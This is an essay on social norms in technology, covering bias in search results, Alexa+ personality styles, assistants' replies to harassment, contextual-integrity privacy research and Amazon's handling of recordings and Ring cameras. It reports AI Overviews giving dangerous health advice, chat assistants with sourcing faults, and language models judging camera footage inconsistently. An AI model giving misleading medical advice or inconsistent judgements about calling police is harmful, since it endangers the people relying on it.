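A low rank can amount to exclusion. In *Sender vs Recipient Orientated Information Systems Revisited*, MacFarlane, Missaoui and colleagues (2022) cite 1990s studies in which 58% of Excite users viewed only the first page of results and about 85% of AltaVista users looked at one screen per query.

In its rater manual, Google tells raters not to count a small site's lack of reputation information for or against it. But the evidence that counts in a site's favour includes awards, news coverage and recommendations from professional societies, which a hospital or a newspaper can get more easily than a retired nurse with a blog. That bias is probably worth having for a query about the symptoms of a heart attack. It is harder to defend for a query about what a village was like in 1950, where the nurse may be the best source.

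Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about the people search results depict. When Noble searched Google for "black girls" around 2010, pornography appeared at the top. She argued that the engine was presenting a racist and sexist stereotype as if it were neutral information, and that a company answerable to advertisers had little reason to notice. Google later changed those results. The original results would also fail under the current manual, which lists "girls" and "pictures of women" among queries that do not seek pornography. Noble's examples establish that a widely used engine ranked such results first, but they cannot show how common skewed results were or whether seeing them changes what people believe.

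### Experiments on gender in image search

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with American labour statistics. The results broadly followed the real proportions of men and women in each occupation, but exaggerated gender stereotypes and showed too few women overall. Women made up 27% of chief executives but only 11% of the people pictured for "CEO".

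Participants also estimated the share of women in various jobs. Two weeks later they saw image results with an altered balance of men and women and estimated again. On average, the images accounted for about 7% of the new estimate, and participants' earlier beliefs accounted for most of the rest. Someone who thought 30% of a profession were women and then saw a page showing 50% would move to about 31%, which is a small shift, though people see many such pages.

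Participants also rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype for the job. This is a problem for a company that improves its search engine by asking people whether the results are good, because raters who follow the manual carefully could still favor a skew that nobody intended.

In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms* (2022), Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio searched for images of "person" in the main languages of 37 countries and found more men in the results for countries with greater gender inequality. They then showed American participants pictures for four unfamiliar trades, including "peruker" (a wig-maker) and "lapidary" (a cutter of gems). Beforehand, participants tended to assume that such a worker was a man. Those who saw about nine men for every woman kept that assumption, while those who saw equal numbers reversed it. The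 effect was probably larger than in the earlier study because few people have firm beliefs about these trades.

In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues found that gender associations were stronger in online images than in online text, and that women appeared less often in the images. The comparison covered more than 3,000 social categories, such as "doctor" or "neighbour". In an experiment with 450 Americans, people who searched Google for images of occupations afterwards held more strongly gendered beliefs than people who searched for written descriptions. A difference remained three days later.

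The effect extends beyond gender. MacFarlane and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson changed the order of search results about political candidates. Participants' preferences moved towards the candidate the ranking favoured, and 75% of participants did not notice the manipulation.

Search results do not always mirror society, although people often defend them by saying that they merely reflect it or the web. Women made up 11% of the chief executives pictured in results but 27% of actual chief executives. Results for "person" also showed too few women, who are about half of all people in equal and unequal countries alike. The results may often reflect the web accurately, since an engine can only show pictures that exist, and a faithful sample will mostly show male executives if photographers mostly portray executives as men. But the experiments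 measured what people came to believe about the world, and a faithful sample of a skewed web can mislead them about that. The content of the web therefore explains some of the skew, but this does not show that the skew is harmless or settle whether any alternative would be neutral.

Google has changed some of these results. Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah reported in 2022 that a search for "CEO" showed more women than before, but adding "United States" to the query brought back much of the old skew toward men. This looks more like fixing a query that had become embarrassing than applying a general norm.

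### When the engine writes the answer

Google's AI Overviews are answers that a language model writes from pages it finds, and they appear above the links. The 2025 edition of the manual added examples for rating them. Google called the update minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that the new examples seem to mirror those for older result boxes, such as those showing an extract from a single page.

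The older standard does not fit composed answers well. Raters judge whether the text in a box meets the searcher's need, and they must check its accuracy before giving it the top rating. But the page quality rating always applies to the page behind a link, so raters do not ask the questions about experience, expertise and reputation that they would ask if the same words appeared on a website. Good sources do not guarantee a good answer, because a model can misread them or combine them badly.

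Google also says in the manual that most queries have no single complete answer, and that engines should offer results from a variety of sites and perspectives. A list of results can do this by placing a hospital's page next to a patients' forum, but a composed answer can do it only if the model reports the disagreement, because few readers click through to the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary and 15% of visits to one without. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Summaries tend to appear for questions that a few sentences can answer, which may explain part of the difference.

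In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from the assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing faults in 31%. Because the study tested assistants, these figures do not apply directly to Google's overviews, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

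In January 2026, the Guardian examined Google's overviews and found several with misleading health advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Specialists said these patients need the opposite, because they often struggle to maintain their weight. Google replied that most of its overviews were accurate, but it removed some of those about liver tests. Because the investigation looked for bad answers, it doesn't show how common they are. Still, raters would give the lowest quality rating to a web page with dangerous advice that contradicts medical consensus, and the pancreatic cancer overview appeared above the pages they hold to that standard.

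Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* reports that in October 2026 Google told publishers to check all AI-written text by hand before publishing it, reminding them that generative models "don't retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words". Google cannot check its own AI overviews by hand when it generates them as soon as someone types a query. It can test samples, supply the model with reliable pages and show no overview where a mistake would be dangerous. Google is the only author of an overview, so any false statement in it is Google's own, unlike one on a page it links to.

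## How home assistants are given manners and a view of the household

A home assistant usually speaks its answers aloud, often in front of several people, so its makers must choose its tone and voice as well as its words. They must also decide who in the house may change those choices. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) at Oxford interviewed 33 people about how they make these decisions. They spoke to staff at Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft Azure IoT, which supplies software for connected devices, between February and April 2025. Nineteen were designers or user researchers, ten were developers, and four managed products or did other research. Most interviews took place at company sites in India and the United Kingdom and lasted about an hour. The researchers asked them to describe specific episodes, such as a launch, a complaint or a decision that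 had felt ethically uncomfortable.

### Shaping, calibrating and repairing expectations

Vishwarupe and colleagues use "rights" to mean what a company has to comply with, including its own policies, the law and safety standards, and "rites" to mean a household's norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect. Staff balance the two in a cycle of shaping, calibrating and repairing what people expect of a device.

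Before a home assistant is released, its designers use defaults, set-up screens and wording to shape how it behaves. Policy required one participant's team to announce that a device was recording, and the designers softened the announcement so that it would not interrupt a conversation. A softer announcement is more polite but easier to miss.

Teams calibrate a home assistant once people are using it. They look for possible signs of discomfort, such as hesitation, long silences and people giving up on a feature, then adjust the device's timing or how much it does without asking. Disuse is weak evidence of discomfort, though, since a family may also stop using a feature because they are bored with it or away on holiday.

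Repairing follows when a device has offended someone. For example, an assistant might read out a reminder about a clinic appointment while the neighbours are over for dinner. Nothing has malfunctioned, so there may be no fault to fix. Participants distinguished technical fixes from admitting that the device had behaved inappropriately and changing its behaviour. The team would then use what it had learned to choose the next set of defaults.

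Vishwarupe and colleagues found four tensions that run through the whole cycle:

- **Automation and autonomy:** heating that adjusts itself saves effort but takes a decision away from the household. Staff limit what the device may do alone, make its actions reversible and ask permission.
- **Helpfulness and intrusiveness:** a reminder to take a pill can come across as care or as nagging. Staff adjust its tone and timing and make it easy to refuse.
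- **Personalisation and predictability:** a device that learns a family's habits can feel like surveillance. Staff ask for consent in stages and restrict learning about sensitive matters.
- **Transparency and obscurity:** a full explanation can overwhelm people, while silence can seem deceptive. Staff use a small, constant signal and offer an explanation on request.

The researchers see these as tensions to manage continually, because a balance can shift without anyone deciding to change it. One participant described an assistant that had become pushy over several releases, although nothing in it had broken.

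The study records what designers and developers say about their work, which may differ from what households experience. A team may believe that its apology restored a family's trust when the family has only stopped complaining. The participants worked for very large companies, mainly on products for India and the UK. The researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals, which may have favoured people who already cared about the subject.

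### The personality styles of Alexa+

Alexa+ is a newer version of Amazon's assistant that runs on large language models. Amazon added three "personality styles" to the original tone in February 2026, according to Android Authority (2026), and a fourth, Sassy, on 12 March. Amazon describes each style as a combination of five traits: expressiveness (how much Alexa+ says), emotional openness (how much enthusiasm it shows), formality, directness (from tactful to blunt) and humour (from dry wit to open sarcasm). Alexa+ might answer a question about the weather with only the forecast in one style and add a joke in another.

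Each setting expresses a norm about how an assistant should behave:

| Setting | Norm it expresses | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Do not take more of people's time than the answer needs | The customer, from Amazon's menu |
| Chill | Talk to people as a relaxed friend would | The customer, from Amazon's menu |
| Sweet | Encourage people and celebrate their successes | The customer, from Amazon's menu |
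| Sassy | Adults may have sarcasm and censored swearing if they ask for it | The customer, after a security check |
| Security check for Sassy | Swearing needs a deliberate decision by an adult | Amazon |
| No Sassy with Amazon Kids | Children should not hear an assistant swear | Amazon, but only where Amazon Kids is on |
| Limits on content in every style | A joking tone does not excuse hate speech or personal attacks | Amazon |

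Amazon lets customers choose Alexa+'s manner but sets the more serious norms itself. Even with the Sassy personality, Alexa+ will not produce explicit sexual content, hate speech or personal attacks, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Adds 'Sassy' Personality To Alexa+* (2026). Amazon says it created the Brief and Sassy personalities because customers asked for them.

None of these four styles is formal, however. Amazon describes both Brief and Sweet as casual, Chill is relaxed by design, and Sassy is informal too. A family that expects younger people to address their elders formally would have to settle for the original tone. Tone can also affect the advice people take away, although Amazon says the styles don't change what Alexa can do. Someone who says he has left his job may want congratulations, or he may need to be asked how he will pay the rent. Sweet, which Amazon calls the customer's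 "biggest cheerleader", is more likely to offer congratulations.

The check on Sassy is weaker than it sounds. On an iPhone it can involve Face ID, which confirms whose phone it is but not anyone's age. Styles are also set per device rather than per person, so once an adult turns Sassy on in the kitchen, everyone there hears it. Reports differ on how far the block for children extends. Engadget's *Alexa+ can now swear, thanks to a new personality style* says that a child's profile anywhere on the account disables Sassy, whereas ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only "Sassy" mode* describes a block on devices set up for children. If the second account is right, a child whose bedroom device is blocked could still hear Sassy in the kitchen. Families that have never turned on Amazon Kids have no such block. Engadget's reporter got nothing stronger than "damn" and "hell" from Sassy,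 which suggests that the swearing is mild.

### Female voices and replies to harassment

Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana all launched with female-sounding default voices, according to Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*. In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, criticised this in its report *I'd Blush if I Could*. The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. UNESCO argued that obedient assistants with women's voices present women as servants and affect how people speak to women. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO blamed the problem on the shortage of women in technical teams, and recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage abuse.

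The companies replied that their assistants had no gender. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, checked this against the pronouns in 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts. "She" or "her" made up 70% to 77% of the pronouns for Alexa, depending on the website, and 81% of those for Siri, although Siri also offered male-sounding voices. Google Assistant, which has no human name, was mostly called "it". The companies' disclaimers evidently did little to offset the effect of a woman's name and voice. Amazon itself called Alexa "her" in its announcement of the personality styles.

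A journalist had tested how the four assistants respond to harassment before UNESCO complained about it. In February 2017 Leah Fessler of Quartz directed sexual remarks and insults at them. Alexa thanked her for the feedback when she insulted it, and Siri told her to stop only after she had said "you're sexy" eight times. According to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*, Amazon said it had introduced a "disengagement mode" that spring, in which Alexa answered sexually explicit questions with replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that". This was two years before UNESCO's report, so the report did not prompt the change.

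In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser tested assistants and chatbots with 35 prompts based on what real customers had said. The commercial assistants mostly evaded them by giving no answer, offering search results or failing to understand. For a larger study, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser collected 2,441 replies and asked 472 people to rate how acceptable each reply would be at work. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusals averaged 0.48, while flirtation and returned insults each averaged 0.34. Yet Cortana refused politely only 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. Raters over 45 particularly disliked jokes. The study measured which replies onlookers consider proper at work, but did not test which ones would make a user stop the abuse.

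When Brookings repeated Fessler's test in July 2020, Siri answered the insult behind the title of UNESCO's report with "I won't respond to that", Alexa made a dismissive noise and Google Assistant asked the user not to talk that way. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, still objected that assistants tended to deflect abuse without calling it wrong. The companies had replaced a norm of tolerating abuse with one of withdrawing from it, which is how many employers would want their staff to handle a rude caller. It is uncertain whether rebuking users would work better. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which rebukes failed to reduce abuse of teaching software and another in which they reduced hate speech on Twitter.

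Apple announced in 2021 that people would choose Siri's voice when setting it up, as UNESCO had recommended. Alexa+ has eight voices, four masculine and four feminine, according to PC-Tablet's *Amazon Introduces a "Sassy" Personality for Alexa+* (2026). But University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) complained in January that assistants still almost always default to female voices. Offering a choice matters less if most people keep the default.

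The evidence that such voices change how people treat women is thin. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a chatbot with a female name and voice received more sexual harassment than one with no signs of gender, but the two were different programs, so gender may not explain the whole gap. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners more often described female-sounding synthetic voices as submissive and male-sounding ones as dominant. Those voices came from a commercial platform that offers sexualised characters, not from home assistants. Neither study measured how anyone later behaved towards a woman. People can still object that a deferential female default expresses a bad norm, even if it has no such effect, but UNESCO's claim about how people speak depends on that effect.

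### Whether children should say "please"

Some parents fear that children who give orders to a device will start giving orders to people. According to *Excuse Me, Robot* (Williams, Grollman and colleagues, 2020), Amazon first developed a mode in which requests failed unless they included "please". After hearing that this would probably backfire, the company made the word optional and had the device praise children who used it. GeekWire reports that Amazon's Echo Dot Kids might say "thanks for asking so nicely".

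The argument for a duty to be polite to home assistants is that manners are partly habits, and parents teach children to say "please" long before the children understand why it matters. One objection is that nobody owes courtesy to a machine. In *If You Ask Nicely*, researchers gave 20 adults an assistant that rebuked impolite requests. Those it rebuked said "please" more often, but many participants said afterwards that it was not entitled to politeness.

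Williams and colleagues raise a different objection, that adding "please" can leave a command just as blunt. "Please bring me a coffee" is still an order, whereas "Could you bring me a coffee?" is an indirect request. They had 30 students give food orders to a robot, beginning with either "Hey, Pepper" or "Excuse me, Pepper". Students who said "Excuse me" made an average of 3.7 indirect requests, compared with 2.3 for the others. The researchers call this evidence weak, and they did not test whether the students then spoke more politely to people.

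In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied whether habits children learn from an agent carry over to other conversations. An animated tablet character controlled by a hidden researcher taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. The children then talked to a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom also slowed down. Without prompting, 77% used the word with the second character and 68% with their parent, but only 18% with the researcher. They mostly used it playfully with parents, as a private joke, and 55% used it again at home. With the unfamiliar researcher, they often waited patiently instead, according to the University of Washington (2021).

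These children used a word they had learned from a machine with people, but adapted it to the person they were talking to. That should somewhat reassure parents who worry about rudeness. It is also a reason to doubt the "please" mode, in which "please" would work much as "bungo" did, as a password that makes a device comply. The study was small, had no comparison group and taught a nonsense word in a single session. Years of giving orders might have a different effect, and Hiniker herself told GeekWire that assistants could still influence children's habits in subtle ways. Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* reports that a Brigham Young University study of 274 adults found no sign that assistants were making them ruder. None of this research shows that saying "please" to a device makes a child kinder to people. Praise seems the better choice, since little is lost if it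 teaches nothing.

### Who is in charge

Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that homes contain unequal relationships of age, gender and dependency, and that a device can cause offence when its designers make wrong assumptions about who has authority over whom. They discuss this only in general terms, but the settings of Alexa+ provide a concrete example. Suppose a woman has registered a device for the kitchen. She lives with her husband and their ten-year-old son, her mother-in-law is staying for a month, and a cleaner comes on Fridays.

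The woman holds the account, so the app lets her choose the kitchen device's voice and style and pass the check required for the Sassy style. This assumes that whoever set up the device may decide for everyone who hears it. That person may just be the one who likes gadgets, and in many families would not have the final say on how anyone speaks at the table.

Her husband can change the style by asking aloud, and she can change it back. Amazon's instructions don't require them to agree, and mention a check on who is speaking only for Sassy, so the boy could presumably replace his mother's Brief with Sweet. Child settings apply to him only if an adult has turned on Amazon Kids.

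The mother-in-law hears whatever style the others have chosen. If she expects formality from younger people, a casual answer may strike her as disrespectful, even though the device is working as Amazon intended. She could ask for another style, but as a guest she may feel it isn't her place to change it.

The cleaner could give the same command but is even less free to do so. Her employer decides whether the device stays on while she works, and its microphone may pick up what she says on the phone. If designers require permission before a device does something new, that permission will usually come from the employer. The style settings have no category for a guest or an employee, so in practice both depend on the account holder to be considerate.

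A device could serve these people better by recognising their voices and keeping separate preferences for each person. But it would then have to identify the mother-in-law and the cleaner, and so collect more information about the two people with the least say over the device.

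## How privacy norms are measured and built into home devices

A mother-in-law might object if the family's kitchen speaker sent her voice to a company she has never dealt with. Her objection would have to be about who receives the recording and on what terms, because her voice is no secret to her family.

Helen Nissenbaum, who with Lucas Introna accused search engines of bias in 2000, later developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its context require. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she explains that sharing information is not in itself a loss of privacy. For example, tenants lose no privacy when they tell a building's owner about their finances, because both sides consider that appropriate, but they would lose some if the owner told the neighbours.

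### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer (the "transmission principle"). If a description leaves one out, people assume different values for it and may disagree without noticing why.

Suppose a smart speaker in a child's bedroom records the child's question and sends the recording to the speaker's maker. The parent who owns the speaker has agreed to this, provided the maker deletes the recording once the speaker has answered. Many families would accept this arrangement. Each row below changes only one of the five parameters.

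| Parameter | Original flow | Changed to | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The speaker | A thermostat | Few people expect a thermostat to listen |
| Recipient | The speaker's maker | An advertiser | An advertiser has no part in answering the question |
| Subject | The family's child | A friend staying the night | The friend's own parents have not agreed |
| Type of information | A recording of the question | The hours when the child is at home | The speaker can answer without it |
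| Condition of transfer | Deletion after the answer | Storage for good | A remark made at six could outlast childhood |

Besides consent, possible conditions of transfer include confidentiality, a judge's warrant and reciprocity. People in the street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. Nissenbaum uses this loss of reciprocity to answer the argument that street cameras are acceptable because any passer-by could have seen the same thing.

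### A survey of 3,840 flows

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, turned the five parameters into a questionnaire. They listed eight devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and thirteen conditions, including "no condition". After dropping combinations that made little sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, they had 3,840 information flows. In one, a fitness tracker sends its owner's exercise routine to the owner's doctor if the owner has consented.

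The researchers recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded 269 who failed an attention check. The remaining 1,731 each rated about 80 flows on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and 36% owned a smart home device.

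Most flows scored below zero. The condition of transfer made a large difference, as these averages show:

| Condition | Score with the least accepted recipient | Score with the most accepted recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 | 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 | 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 | −0.87 |
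| The recipient uses it for advertising | −1.51 | −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition under which data flows had a positive acceptability score for every recipient, including the police and intelligence agencies. Flows were less acceptable when the data was stored indefinitely or used for advertising than when no condition was stated.

The result for consent is less reassuring for companies than it seems, because people usually "consent" to a device by accepting its privacy policy, and flows that the policy permits scored below zero for nearly every recipient. Participants presumably had in mind a better-informed kind of consent than ticking a box. One of them remarked afterwards that a customer can agree to a policy without reading it, and resolved to be more careful about approving of consent given that way.

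Scores varied much more between recipients and conditions than between devices and types of information. This suggests that people care more about who gets the information, and why, than about which device sends it. But the study design probably exaggerated the difference, because each participant rated only one device sending one type of information but saw the recipients and conditions side by side, which invites comparison.

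Every survey question was about data on the device's owner, so the results don't show what people think about recording children, guests or cleaners. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest how the maker of a talking toy could find out about children. The maker would keep the toy, the child, the recording and the recipient the same in each question, and ask whether people would accept the data flow if the recording were deleted within 24 hours, or if a parent could delete it through a website.

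### Predicting one user's norms

Averages are of limited use to a smart speaker that has to act on one person's wishes, and asking that person also works badly. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, point out that people who face constant questions say yes to get on with what they were doing, and that many keep default settings they don't like. Their paper proposes using collaborative filtering, the technique that early recommender systems used to match people with similar tastes. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, worked out the details of this approach and tested it.

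The input is a list of numbers for each user, one for each flow, running from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). Most lists have gaps. To compare users u and v, the software adds up their differences on the flows for which it knows both preferences:

separation(u, v) = Σ |pᵤ(x) − pᵥ(x)|

Here pᵤ(x) is user u's preference about flow x. The software then finds the users with the smallest separation who have answered the missing question and averages their answers.

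Suppose a kitchen speaker's owner has refused to share data with its maker (−1) and her internet provider (−1), but hasn't said whether outside developers may have it. A second user refuses to share with the maker (−1) or developers (−1), while a third accepts sharing with both (1 and 1). The maker is the only recipient that both she and the other users have answered about, so her distance from the second user is 0 and from the third is 2. If the software uses only the closest user's answers, it predicts that she would refuse to share with developers (−1).

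The last step turns the prediction into a norm. In the simplest version, a prediction of −0.25 or lower becomes a prohibition and one of 0.25 or higher becomes a permission. Anything in between produces no norm, and the device has to find out some other way, for instance by asking. The woman's speaker would therefore not send her data to developers.

Serramia and colleagues also describe thresholds that depend on confidence, so that a low-confidence prediction produces no norm. In their example, even at full confidence, the software prohibits a flow only if the prediction is about −0.67 or lower, but permits one if it is 0.33 or higher. A prediction of −0.5 would therefore produce no norm, while 0.5 would permit the flow. This is odd, because one would expect a privacy tool to prohibit more readily than it permits.

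The researchers tested the predictions on 1,737 people's answers about smart assistants, given on a scale from 1 to 5. For 347 of these people, they hid a fifth of each person's answers and predicted them from the other respondents' answers. The average error was 0.60 points, compared with 1.04 for predicting the population's average answer for everyone and 1.61 for random guesses. For the 100 people whose answers varied most, the error rose to 0.75. The method could also identify people who disagreed with the majority. For example, most respondents disliked sharing video-call data with the assistant's provider, but the method often correctly predicted who would not mind.

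An average error does not measure how often a device would permit something its user would have forbidden, which is the most serious mistake. In a second test, 47 people rated norms predicted for them alongside random ones. The predicted norms scored higher, but they closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' ratings and a perfect score. I don't think that is enough for devices to stop asking users what they want.

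The method also assumes one user per device. In the shared kitchen, a permission inferred from the account holder's answers would cover the voices of her mother-in-law and the cleaner too.

### Is a majority preference a norm?

Serramia and colleagues use "norm" to mean a permission or prohibition inferred from what one person would probably want. Apthorpe and colleagues use it to mean what people on average find acceptable. Neither is by itself a social norm in Cristina Bicchieri's sense, which depends on what people believe others do and expect. Everyone on a street might dislike doorbell cameras but assume that the neighbours welcome them. A survey would then show a strong preference against the cameras, but nobody would feel any pressure to take one down.

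An average score may not represent the view of most participants. A score of zero could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half strongly approve and half strongly disapprove.

Nissenbaum treats a flow that breaks an established norm as suspect, but she also applies a moral test to the norm itself, judging it by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of its context. Medical confidentiality does well on this test because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Protecting health can also justify telling public health officials about an infectious disease over the patient's objection. By this reasoning, even a large majority in favour of recording cleaners would not by itself make the practice acceptable, since the cleaners' interests count too. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she presumes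 that they reflect a settled compromise. She concedes that critics may find this naive, and that some norms survive because they suit the powerful.

Privacy preferences can also change as people get used to a product. Power meters, fitness trackers and thermostats got the least negative scores in Apthorpe and colleagues' survey, and the researchers speculate that familiarity had made people more accepting. If so, a company could release a product with an unpopular data flow, wait a few years and then measure a norm that favours it. Seymour and colleagues also found that 94% of the 85 voice-assistant studies with human participants drew wholly or mostly on North Americans and Europeans, so the results may not hold in the Indian homes that some of the designers in the Oxford study build for.

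Measured preferences are still useful evidence. When people object to their data being used for advertising, no matter who receives it, a company that wants to use home recordings that way should have a good argument.

### Amazon's handling of Alexa recordings

Until March 2025, some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process their commands itself. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Amazon said Alexa's new generative features need the computing power of its cloud. It automatically switched customers who had used the option to "Don't save recordings", which sends their audio to Amazon but stops the company from keeping it.

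In Nissenbaum's terms, Amazon became a recipient of information that previously had none, and offered a condition of transfer in exchange. Participants in Apthorpe and colleagues' study would probably not have considered this a fair exchange, because adding "if the information is not stored" made a statistically significant difference to fewer than 10% of the flows tested, although the researchers' strict threshold could have hidden moderate effects. Choosing the remaining option also disables Voice ID, the feature that tells speakers apart, according to WashU's *How Alexa is listening*.

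Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the withdrawn option not to send voice recordings. Such low use is a fair reason to spend little on the option, but it is weak evidence that people were happy to send their recordings, because the option existed on only three models, in the United States and in English, and people tend to keep defaults they dislike.

In 2023 the US government filed a complaint accusing Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, according to the complaint as reported by the Press Herald. The Federal Trade Commission said Amazon did not delete transcripts of children's speech from all its databases, even when parents asked it to. It also said Amazon had used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa. Children's recordings were valuable for training because children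 speak differently from adults.

Amazon replied that it required verifiable parental consent before switching on the children's service and let parents decide how long it kept recordings. But consent is not enough under the US children's privacy rule, which also forbids a service to keep a child's information longer than is reasonably necessary to provide the service. The rule regulates the same parameter as the last row of the bedroom example, and it is consistent with the views of the survey participants, who disliked indefinite storage whoever the recipient was.

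Amazon settled for $25 million. The court order, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, requires the company to delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep them. Deletion is now the default for these inactive profiles, whereas before it depended on parents finding the right setting. The order also bars Amazon from using recordings to build or improve products after a customer has asked it to delete them.

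### Ring, neighbours and the police

Ring, which Amazon owns, makes doorbell and security cameras. In 2019 it began letting police ask owners for footage, according to UNC School of Law's *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch* (2025). It ended that feature in 2024, according to Engadget's *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*, but later introduced another called Community Requests. Police post a request for help with an investigation, and owners choose whether to send particular videos. Owners have to judge what deserves police attention, and researchers have also asked language models to make the same judgement.

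With Search Party, which Ring launched in September 2025, a neighbour who has lost a dog supplies a picture and a description. Software then looks for the dog in clips that nearby outdoor cameras have saved to Ring's cloud. If it finds a match, it alerts the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip. Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* explains that the search is on by default for these cameras.

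Search Party's software searches a clip unless the camera's owner has objected beforehand, but it shares the clip with the neighbour only if the owner agrees. Ring's assurance that owners stay in control is therefore accurate for sharing but weaker for searching.

In February 2026 Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl, and many viewers found it sinister. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), they wondered whether the system would track people next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Ring could combine it with Familiar Faces, which recognises visitors by their faces. The objection was that Ring could search for people instead of dogs without changing the rest of the system.

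Ring answered that Search Party does not process human biometrics. But Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had written in a leaked email, quoted in Biometric Update's *Ring expands 'Search Party' function from lost dogs to broader surveillance*, that the technology was "first for finding dogs" and that he could see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods". The email makes the viewers' worry look reasonable, though it does not show that Ring had built a search for people.

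Days after the advertisement, Ring and Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras for police forces, cancelled a plan to connect Flock to Community Requests. Many people took this as a response to the outcry. Ring said the work would have needed more time and resources than expected, and both companies said no customer's video had reached Flock. Search Party, which was unrelated to Flock, stayed in service.

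In August Ring announced a new form of encryption, which it planned to make the default on all its cameras from September. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Ring Adds New Encryption to Address Camera Privacy Concerns* (2026), only the customer holds the permanent key to stored videos. With the customer's approval, Ring gets a temporary key to run features such as video search, then discards it. Ring's policy already barred Amazon and outsiders from viewing footage without the customer's consent. The encryption is meant to enforce that norm technically, so that customers no longer have to rely on the company's word. Owners can still give footage to the police when asked.

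All these protections depend on the camera owner's consent. This fits the findings of Apthorpe and colleagues, whose participants accepted information being sent even to the police if the owner had agreed. But those participants were judging information about the owner, whereas a doorbell camera mostly films other people.

This difference is at issue in a lawsuit over Ring's Familiar Faces feature. The feature is off by default, but once an owner turns it on, it can name up to 50 people as they arrive. In June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued on behalf of people whose faces such cameras may scan without their knowledge or consent. Biometric Update's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* reports that the companies want the case dismissed, arguing in part that the plaintiffs have not plausibly alleged that Ring collected their biometric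 data. The judge had not ruled when that report appeared. The companies' argument may be legally sound, but visitors would find it hard to answer because they can't tell from the doorstep whether the feature is on.

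## Whether language models judging home-camera footage apply consistent norms

Owners of Ring cameras decide which videos to send to the police. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how language models would make a similar decision. They looked for two kinds of norm inconsistency. One is applying different norms to similar situations, such as calling the police about one stranger trying car doors but ignoring another. The other is reaching a judgement that does not fit one's own account of the facts, such as calling the police about a man while saying he is only delivering a parcel.

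### The experiment with Ring videos

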